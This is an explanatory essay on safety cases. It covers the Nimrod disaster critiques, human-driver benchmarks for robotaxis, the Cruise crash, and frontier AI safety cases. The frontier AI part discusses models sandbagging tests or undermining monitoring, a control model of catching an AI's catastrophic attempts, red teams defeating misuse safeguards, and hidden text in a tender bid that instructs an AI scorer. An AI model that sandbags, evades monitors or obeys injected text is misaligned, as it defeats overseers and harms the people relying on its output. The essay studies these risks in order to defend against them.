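Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks part of the trouble is that engineers writing a safety case set out to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) argues that this encourages confirmation bias, and that the regulator may then adopt the engineers' way of thinking instead of challenging it. She also observes that approval usually depends on whether a system reduces the risk of particular losses to an acceptable level, but that regulators differ greatly in how they decide this and what evidence they require.

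The objection applies to any safety case, however well its writers phrase the claims. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that keeping confirmation bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related problem, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little time making the system safe. It cites the Nimrod as an example and describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

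Haddon-Cave's view was milder. He thought a competent safety case would have saved XV230, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable". But he also thought military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" and had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence.

Safety engineers argued over Leveson's criticism on a mailing list in 2014. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why engineers who check civil aviation designs didn't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it was such a problem. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer saw no systematic bias among safety case assessors.

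These are personal impressions, and the 737 MAX has since weakened Ladkin's suggestion that civil aviation avoids the problem. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react passed certification under ordinary airworthiness rules. But this supports his wider point that safety cases aren't the only source of the problem. Under either system, people can look for confirmation of what they already believe.

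*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) also contains an objection to the term "confirmation bias". The writer was willing to accept that people might wrongly conclude that a system is "acceptably safe" more often with safety cases than with a list of required protective measures, but wanted to keep the term for its original meaning in psychology.

The distinction is useful for the Nimrod. Confirmation bias may well explain why people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and perhaps why nobody questioned the reassuring claim about fire suppression, but it doesn't explain well why a company concealed unfinished work or an adviser signed reports it hadn't read.

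Pressure on the MOD team also played a part. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20%. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained, but did not excuse, why the team's leaders gave the safety case too little attention. A 1998 review of the Nimrod fleet had warned that shrinking resources threatened safety, and officials had dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment. A team under that pressure might also have handled a list of required measures badly, although an item such as "fire suppression in every bay with fuel and a hot duct" would have been harder to tick by mistake.

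### The replies from York

Researchers at the University of York, who developed much of the method behind safety cases, accept much of the criticism. Hawkins groups Leveson's objections under three headings, which he thinks echo Haddon-Cave's findings. They are confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance (developers write the safety case once the design is complete) and the paperwork exercise (the aim is only to produce a document).

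Habli and colleagues also take confirmation bias seriously, but they reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Researchers at York and Adelard said early on that the safety case should develop along with the system. That approach answers an objection to the method, but it was not possible for the Nimrod, whose designers had finished their work decades before anyone asked for a safety case.

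Kelly had described several of the Nimrod's problems in an article of January 2008, almost two years before the Review appeared. Haddon-Cave suggested making the article compulsory reading. One of its seven traps is the "apologetic safety case", which developers write when a redesign would cost too much, with arguments such as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Another is to claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log. The Nimrod's log would have shown that this claim was false. Kelly also warns that organisations train people to write safety cases but often neglect the skills needed to challenge them.

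Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised Haddon-Cave that, for old aircraft, it was counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that the designers should have written decades earlier. They said engineers should instead start with the aircraft's current use, identify the hazards and their controls, and decide where the controls are inadequate. In the safety case, engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and indicate where further work is needed.

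Hawkins has writers look for problems as they write the argument. They investigate the top-level claim instead of assuming it is true, and after adding each level of claims they stop to look for defeaters, as in the insulin pump example. He also keeps the argument about risk separate from arguments about the quality of the evidence. Everything in the risk argument must bear directly on how a hazard could arise, so readers don't have to search for that reasoning among pages about staff training and procedures.

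For H73, this would mean stopping at the claim "the bay has fire detection and suppression" and asking what would show that it was false. The obvious way to find out is to inspect the bay. The insulin pump is a simplified example, so it doesn't show that the method would work under the commercial pressure and poor supervision that affected the Nimrod. A team that already believes the answer can look for problems superficially, just as it can fill in a hazard log superficially.

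### "Risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to stress that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". He also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have a single, concise risk case, backed by one register of risks.

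The government responded on 16 December 2009. According to slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and rejected the new name, but the list of rejections gives no reasons. The MOD may have wanted to keep its terminology consistent. The definition of a safety case in the regulator's manual comes from a defence standard that is not limited to aircraft, so the MOD would have had to change its terminology more widely or use a different term for aviation alone. It may also have thought that it could make the important changes without a new name. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued the same day, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed "a new approach to Safety Cases" among the plans the government had accepted.

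The regulator's manual still defines a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe", but it also requires the people responsible for risks to life to show how they manage those risks. It is hard to judge whether the old name encourages complacency. "The risks are controlled" is as general as "the system is safe", but it prompts a reader to ask which risks and which controls. It also lets a project team report that one risk remains uncontrolled without appearing to have failed at the whole task. The MOD team's rating of H73 shows the limits of this wording, since "Tolerable" was already a statement about risk.

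The Ministry of Defence's guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the top-level claim "System X is acceptably Safe" as weaker than a claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate within a named operating concept. For the Nimrod, an accurate operating concept would have included air-to-air refuelling and use of the hot duct during flight, which together created the most likely route to the fire. The guidance also warns that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument omits than to check what it contains.

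## Self-driving vehicles: safety measured against a human driver

The RAF's Nimrod team treated thirty years of flying as evidence of safety. Companies that run self-driving cars also rely on their cars' driving records, but compare them with those of human drivers. The top-level claim for such a car is usually that it is free from unreasonable risk, safer than a human driver, or at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

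*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document from Britain's Department for Transport, describes a draft regulation of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Manufacturers would have to submit a safety case and show that the automated system is free from unreasonable risk. The system would also have to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". If adopted, the regulation should come into force in early 2027.

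"Free from unreasonable risk" has the same weakness as "acceptably safe", because somebody still has to decide which risks are reasonable. Comparing a fleet with human drivers partly solves this, because the comparison doesn't require a definition of "safe". If human drivers in a city have 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet with 2 is not safer than they are.

Comparison with a human driver sets only an overall level of performance. One company might reach it with better sensors, another by making its cars drive slowly or keeping them off the road in heavy rain. An engineer can't tell from the crash rate which safeguards a particular design needs. An average also allows trade-offs between people, so a fleet that injured fewer passengers and more cyclists could still do better than human drivers overall.

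### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". When applying the test, the transport secretary must pay particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. This statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

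The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. The consultation was open until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027 (British Insurance Brokers' Association [BIBA], 2026). The standard is law, but the principles that give it detail are not yet in force.

How strict the standard is depends on which human driver it uses. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the Act, considered three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so "careful and competent" is stricter. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that it is also the legal benchmark for judging human driving, but people in the department's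 workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority defines it more concretely for the lane-keeping systems it assesses, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British draft describes the standard through ten principles about behaviour. Some would pass the exclusion test, such as "comply with speed limits", which rules out a car that speeds. Others are almost uninformative. For example, a reviewer can't name a design excluded by the principle that vehicles should "interact safely with all road users" without first deciding what "safely" means. The principle that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design falls in between. A reviewer can ask how the car detects that it is about to exceed those limits, but the draft requires only "appropriate strategies" for what happens next.

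The department considered a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early deployments in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. A fair benchmark would also be hard to choose, because risk varies by road type and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

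### How many miles it takes

The American figures show how much driving a numerical claim about deaths would need. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below *r*, its operator therefore needs about

*m* = 3/*r*

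miles without a death. This is the "rule of three". The US rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The requirement is then

3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles

Waymo, which runs the largest American service, lists mileages for five areas that add up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is almost enough, but only if nobody died in any crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault. A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. The company's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether anyone died.

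A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death.

The answer also depends on what people count. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In the same places, excluding motorways, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. Against this benchmark, the rule of three requires only 136 million miles. But 50 million miles without a fatal crash is still weak evidence, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about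 a one-in-three chance of the same record.

A stricter benchmark increases the number of miles required. If careful and competent drivers had half the national death rate, the requirement would double to about 545 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the vehicles' death rate stays constant, although companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities. As with the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, nobody can collect this much evidence before the system goes into service.

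### What the crash records show

Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can draw conclusions about them much sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The Department for Transport cites its finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes.

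*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a newer company study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles to September 2025. According to a Waymo blog post republished by Awan (2026), the same journal has accepted the company's two new studies on time and location after peer review. Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the human benchmark for where and when Waymo's cars drive, which is disproportionately in dense areas and late at night. Human drivers with the same driving pattern would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. The adjustment favours Waymo, but leaving it out would compare night driving in city centres with a much easier mix of trips.

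The insurance institute's preprint is independent of Waymo but has not yet been peer-reviewed. Companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, so Teoh and colleagues read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars.

| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
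|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| | | Airbag deployed | 86% | 80–93% |
| | | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78–100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| | | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

For Waymo's current service, this is good evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers. Two teams with different methods and interests reached the same conclusion, and chance can't explain differences of this size. The evidence doesn't show that self-driving cars in general are safer, because other companies publish little or no mileage and outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them. Even for Waymo, the reduction in the preprint ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure rests on two crashes.

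Some of the difference in injuries arises because driverless cars are often empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all American operators, found that someone was hurt in 28% of crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people in danger may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis also add traffic. *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), from Streetsblog SF, a news site that campaigns for public transport, cites a finding that robotaxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Added traffic matters for the British Act's second aim because total harm can rise while harm per mile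 falls.

Streetsblog SF also objects that the institute counted only collisions. A car that passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance can endanger people without adding to the collision count.

We can learn little from the averages about some of the people most at risk. In the preprint, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could be much safer for cyclists than human drivers are, or much more dangerous. Breaking the total down helps engineers somewhat. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, which suggests that they brake and keep their distance well, but it doesn't show which sensor or piece of software an engineer could safely remove.

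All these studies depend on the companies' own crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts. In 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police because the account didn't mention the injury.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then began a manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop intended to reduce the chance of a further crash. It dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

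*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging of the pedestrian to the car's failure to detect that she was underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) identifies several earlier limitations in the software: it didn't recognise that another car was about to hit her, it lost track of her after that impact, and by the time the robotaxi began to move again, it no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run somebody over. One simple safeguard would have been for the robotaxi to wait, after hitting a pedestrian, until a person at the remote centre confirmed that it was safe to move.

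The claims below are illustrations, ordered roughly from general to specific.

| Claim | Would it have exposed the missing safeguard? |
|---|---|
| The car is free from unreasonable risk | Only to a reader who had already thought of someone trapped underneath |
| The fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers | No, because one rare kind of crash barely changes the rate |
| After a collision, the car moves to a minimal risk condition | No, because the car was trying to do this when it dragged her |
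| If the car detects a person underneath, it does not move | No, because the car did not detect her |
| The car does not move while anyone is underneath it | Yes, because a reader can ask how the car would know |

One such accident in Waymo's 50 million miles would have raised its rate only from 1.28 to 1.30 reportable crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues would still have reported a 68% reduction.

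The claim about a minimal risk condition is specific and testable, but it assumes that moving is safer than staying put. That is often true when a car is blocking traffic, but it was false when a person was under the car. Tests that checked only whether the car reached the roadside could not have revealed this.

A car that cannot detect people underneath it would always satisfy the claim "If the car detects a person underneath, it does not move", so this wording does not fix the problem. The last claim in the table is about the person instead of the car's information about her. To support it, engineers need a specification that the car can follow, such as "after any collision, stay still until a remote assistant has confirmed that nobody is underneath". They also need to assume that the car registers every impact with a person and that the assistant can find out what is under the car. A reviewer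 could challenge both assumptions by asking for the camera views and the results of impact tests.

This specification creates its own risk, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another collision. The claim shows that the developer would have to compare that risk with the risk of dragging someone, but it doesn't settle which option to choose.

The British standard might also have exposed the problem, if reviewers had treated it as a standard of behaviour. A careful driver who has just hit somebody gets out and looks before moving the car. But none of the ten draft principles mentions what to do after a collision; the closest is that the vehicle should minimise harm when safety risks occur. The Department for Transport expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. The Cruise car shows a weakness in that reasoning,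 because a test adapted from human driving may omit abilities that examiners don't check in people, such as remembering that they have just hit someone, since people can be expected to have them.

It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise had considered a claim like the last one in the table. The company commissioned an outside investigation, but the investigators excluded safety engineering practices from its scope. The accident also showed how much regulators depend on an operator's account. Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. The company then failed to volunteer that information to regulators.

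### Lists of things to consider

A developer can write the right claim only after thinking of the hazard. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is meant to help with this. It requires a safety case and provides long lists of hazards, types of failure and common oversights. Developers must address the listed items that apply to their vehicle, but they choose the safeguards themselves. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or brakes, and it sets no target crash rate.

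Suppose one item on such a list were "a person trapped under the vehicle after a collision" (my example, not a quotation from UL 4600). A developer would have to describe how the car prevents further injury, argue that the situation can't arise, or leave a gap that an assessor could see. None of this requires any driving. A developer who only has to show a low crash rate can overlook the item until somebody is hurt, and perhaps even after that.

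Lists can include only what somebody has thought of, and they are easy to answer superficially, as the fire entry in the Nimrod's hazard log showed. UL 4600 at least calls for an argument that an assessor can question.

A crash rate covers hazards that nobody listed, because an injury counts whatever caused it. It is therefore a useful check on whether the hazard list was good enough, provided that somebody also investigates individual crashes. Regulators have reason to ask for both the rate and the list. Before deployment, there is little driving to count, so the safety case relies mostly on the list.

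### Baselines for other AI systems

Researchers have proposed comparisons for AI systems that don't drive. In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues proposed reusable templates for AI safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Most of the team work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They want safety cases to contain explicit claims, evidence and "well-defined comparators or baselines", so that people can assess risks consistently across systems.

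Part of Lee and colleagues' reasoning is that AI developers often lack a correct answer to test against. Developers instead measure many AI systems against people or older software that nobody formally certified, and argue that the new system is "no worse than baseline". Lee and colleagues call this marginal-risk reasoning, and acknowledge that it weakens the deductive side of the argument and makes it more dependent on statistics.

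Naming the baseline is clearly better than claiming "the system is acceptably safe", because it gives a reviewer something to measure. The reviewer can also challenge the choice of baseline, such as whether it should be the average driver or a careful one. But a baseline can't reveal a kind of failure that it doesn't contain. One of the team's case studies is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Suppose, with invented figures, that human assessors choose the wrong bid in 5% of tenders and the system does so in 4%. The claim "no worse than human assessors" is then true, but a bidder might still be able to hide text in a document that instructs the system to give that bid the top score. A human assessor would ignore the instruction, so the human error rate doesn't show that the system needs protection against it. The developer would need a separate claim, such as "no text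 inside a bid can change the scoring rules", and testers who try to disprove it.

Lee and colleagues also warn that an outside supplier may update the underlying model without the owner's control or even knowledge. A result of 4% against 5% applies only to the version the testers used. After an update, the owner has to repeat the comparison or show that the change could not have affected the result. The safety case should state who will do this and how they will learn that the model has changed.

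## Frontier AI: from "the model cannot cause harm" to "the safeguards prevent it"

A system that evaluates tenders has one job, so its developer can compare it with the people who used to do that job. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, do too many things for one comparison to cover. Their developers worry most about rare but very large harms, such as a major cyberattack carried out with a model's help. In a safety case, a developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm (an inability argument) or that safeguards prevent it. Whether a reader can tell from the case which safeguards the model needs depends largely on which argument the developer makes.

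### From "no catastrophe" to particular outcomes

Most later work on safety cases for frontier AI stems from two papers published in 2024. One of them, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024), defines a catastrophe as devastation of a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It suggests that the probability of a catastrophe should stay below a limit, for example 0.1%, for as long as the safety case applies.

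They consider the claim that an AI system "won't cause a catastrophe" too abstract to analyse. The developer therefore replaces it with a list of unacceptable outcomes and argues that none of them will happen. Two of their examples are that the system will not develop weapons of mass destruction and that its weights will not leave the developer's servers. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions.)

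Both claims are more concrete than "no catastrophe", but the one about weapons, like the insulin pump claim about hypoglycaemia, names an outcome without saying how the system might cause it. The claim about weights is a better guide to which safeguards are needed. One of its subclaims is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. Its truth depends only on the thieves' abilities and the developer's security, and auditors can test it by trying to break in. An engineer who reads it can ask who has access to the servers and whether anyone would notice a very large file leaving them.

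The developer then has to argue that each outcome won't happen. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | The system could not cause the harm, given the measures around it | The robber is in jail |
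| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond |

A control argument can show how much a particular safeguard contributes. Suppose an AI system might repeatedly attempt something catastrophic, and the developer will shut everything down after catching one attempt. Let *s* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the probability that the developer catches it. If neither happens, the system can try again. With independent attempts, the probability that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

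*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s*/(*s* + *c*)

With invented values of 0.01 for *s* and 0.9 for *c*, the result is about 1.1%. If removing a monitor lowers *c* to 0.09, the result rises to 10%. The attempts would not be independent, because a system that escapes notice may learn about the controls. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the system some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

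### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

The other founding paper comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components:

- **Objectives** define "safe enough". In their sketch, the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 10⁻⁷ a year.
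- **Arguments** and **evidence** have the same roles as in other safety cases.
- **Scope** sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system and how.

The objectives must concern outcomes, so a developer can't replace them with the claim that it followed a standard or used the latest tests. Outcome-based objectives leave the choice of safeguards open, as goal-setting regulations do for chemical plants.

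The scope matters because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a finished model. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. If the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The figure of 10⁻⁷ is precise but extremely hard to support. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to be 95% confident in it. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and expect early safety cases to use broader objectives or limits on capabilities.

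Their paper and the one by Clymer and Gabrieli's team quickly became standard references. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that two major international reports on AI safety used both papers to define safety cases, and that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built directly on the four kinds of argument.

### The cyber inability template

One result was *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Researchers at GovAI and the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published it in November. They wanted to make explicit an argument that developers were already making implicitly when they tested models for dangerous capabilities. They use "inability" strictly, to mean that the system can't do the harmful thing even without any safeguards.

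The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on that risk, because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably and a number would make the method look more rigorous than it was. They also left it to others to decide what counts as acceptable. The claim therefore has no content until the lower levels supply it, which they do in three steps.

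A risk model combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the system can't help even with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference is open to doubt because tasks that are harder for people may not be harder for an AI system.

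**From risk models to proxy tasks.** Testers can't let a model attack a power station, so they use proxy tasks that are safe to run and easy to mark. A proxy task is useful only if a model that fails it would also fail in the real setting. The developer also needs a pass mark, preferably based on experiments that measure how well people of different skill levels do without the model. In the example, the system must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

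**From proxy tasks to results.** Testers may run the system automatically, have an evaluator supervise it, measure how much it helps people who use it, or combine these methods. The lowest claim is that the system did not score above the apprentice level on a particular set of tasks, which anyone with the results can check.

Going down these levels turns a vague statement about risk into one that a single test result could refute. But a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers failed to bring out what it can do. The template therefore includes claims about the effort testers put into prompts, software tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. It also covers "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

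The test for discriminating evidence shows why this effort matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an incapable model would score low with probability 0.95. If the testers make little effort, a capable model might also score low with probability 0.5. Starting from even odds, a low score raises the probability that the model is incapable to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.66. If thorough testing cuts a capable model's probability of scoring low to 0.05, the same score raises the probability that the model is incapable to 0.95.

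Goemans and colleagues list other defeaters that are harder to quantify. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which its model does badly. Some attack methods are secret, so the list of risk models may omit them. Tests on separate skills may miss what the model can do when it combines them. Goemans and colleagues recommend outside checks on the choice of tasks and cautious pass marks.

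### What inability says about safeguards

The lowest claim in the template passes the exclusion test because it rules out any model that scores above the limit. However, it does not distinguish between sets of safeguards. A reviewer applying the removal test could take away every filter and account check without making the claim false, because the developer claims inability "even absent any safeguards".

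An inability case can reasonably leave safeguards unspecified while the model cannot cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a model's lack of capability as an argument against the need for heightened safeguards, and requires explicit ones once a model has dangerous capabilities. But when a model scores above the limit on the proxy tasks, the inability argument fails. The tasks may suggest which capability to worry about, but the reader can't tell from them whether to restrict access, filter answers or keep the model off the market.

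The template requires some precautions against novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance. The developer must monitor for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and be able to take the system offline quickly. But the developer would need much the same safeguards for almost any new danger. Goemans and colleagues add that harm may come faster than the developer can respond, and that a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

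A developer can avoid the gap by stating in advance what will replace inability. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give a short argument of this form, in which the systems are likely to be safe if they can't copy themselves and survive on the internet, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions well enough. Once the systems can do this, the reader knows that the argument depends on security and monitoring. "Well enough" still needs a threshold, but the claim rules out a capable system with no monitoring.

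The four authors expected inability arguments to work only for a limited time. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on how far they extend to more powerful systems. They reasoned that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers of then-current systems relied largely on inability arguments, but this soon began to change. By May 2025, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) was quoting OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold. Anthropic had gone further and activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its latest model. These decisions show how quickly an inability claim can expire, and a favourable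 cyber result from 2024 is weak evidence about a model released two years later. However, both companies were chiefly concerned with biological or chemical weapons, so their decisions don't show that the cyber argument had failed by then.

Even before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, its developers may also become unable to show that it cannot cause harm. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) considers a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. They may have other reasons to think it isn't deceiving them, but they can't simply argue that it is incapable of doing so. A low test score is weak evidence of inability, because a capable model might deliberately produce the same score.

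### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

The example safety case of May 2025 starts from the opposite assumption. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, suppose that tests have already shown the unprotected model could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that, with its safeguards, the model doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold T. The case has three main claims under this one:

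- The model can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The safeguards in the example are training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates to fix them. Clymer and colleagues say other combinations could work. The argument depends on how much time a person trying to misuse the model would have to spend getting past the combined safeguards.

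The developer measures this with a red team, a group of people it pays to try to defeat the safeguards. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member of the team takes to get useful answers. In a separate test, it estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then extrapolates from the results to estimate the delay for any number of requests.

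#### From effort to expected harm

A delay isn't yet a risk. To convert one into the other, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which compares expected harm with and without the AI assistant. In each situation, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the probability that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

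The safeguards enter through *p*(*t*). Suppose a novice would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add a delay E(*r*). The link between the two versions of the assistant is

p_protected(*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) = p_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Because some people give up before then, fewer attempts succeed.

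Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten attempts a year and each success would cause $100 million in damage. Half the people give up after 30 days and half after 90. The chance of success rises by 0.02 percentage points a day without an assistant and by 0.1 points a day with an unprotected one. If the developer sets T at $10 million a year, the results are as follows.

| Situation | Extra delay for each day's requests | Average chance of success | Expected damage a year | Uplift | Within T? |
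|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 1.2% | $12 million | – | – |
| Unprotected assistant | None | 6% | $60 million | $48 million | No |
| Weaker safeguards | 1 day | 3% | $30 million | $18 million | No |
| Stronger safeguards | 3 days | 1.5% | $15 million | $3 million | Yes |

The developer can also work backwards to derive a requirement for the safeguards. To keep the uplift within $10 million, the safeguards must add at least about 1.7 days of delay for each day's requests. A red team can then test whether a design meets this requirement.

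The removal test is now informative too. If removing account bans cut the delay from three days to one, the claim that the risk is below T would become false. If removing identity checks cut it only to two days, the uplift would rise to $8 million and the claim would still hold. The reviewer would learn that the identity checks provide some margin but that the argument doesn't depend on them. Reviewers can use the case to tell when the safeguards are too weak, though it doesn't determine which ones to use.

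#### When a safeguard fails after release

Far more people will look for weaknesses after release than before it. In the example, the developer doesn't release the model if its estimated risk is above T, keeps testing the safeguards while the model is in use, and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. The correction might be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

The month is arbitrary, but the developer has to defend it. Clymer and colleagues simulate all the safeguards suddenly failing. People who had just begun an attempt would still need time to complete it, so the risk would rise gradually. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to reach T, which leaves the developer two months to spare. If somebody could cause the harm within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. They also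 expect the method to work badly when a few requests are enough to cause harm.

#### How much the numbers can bear

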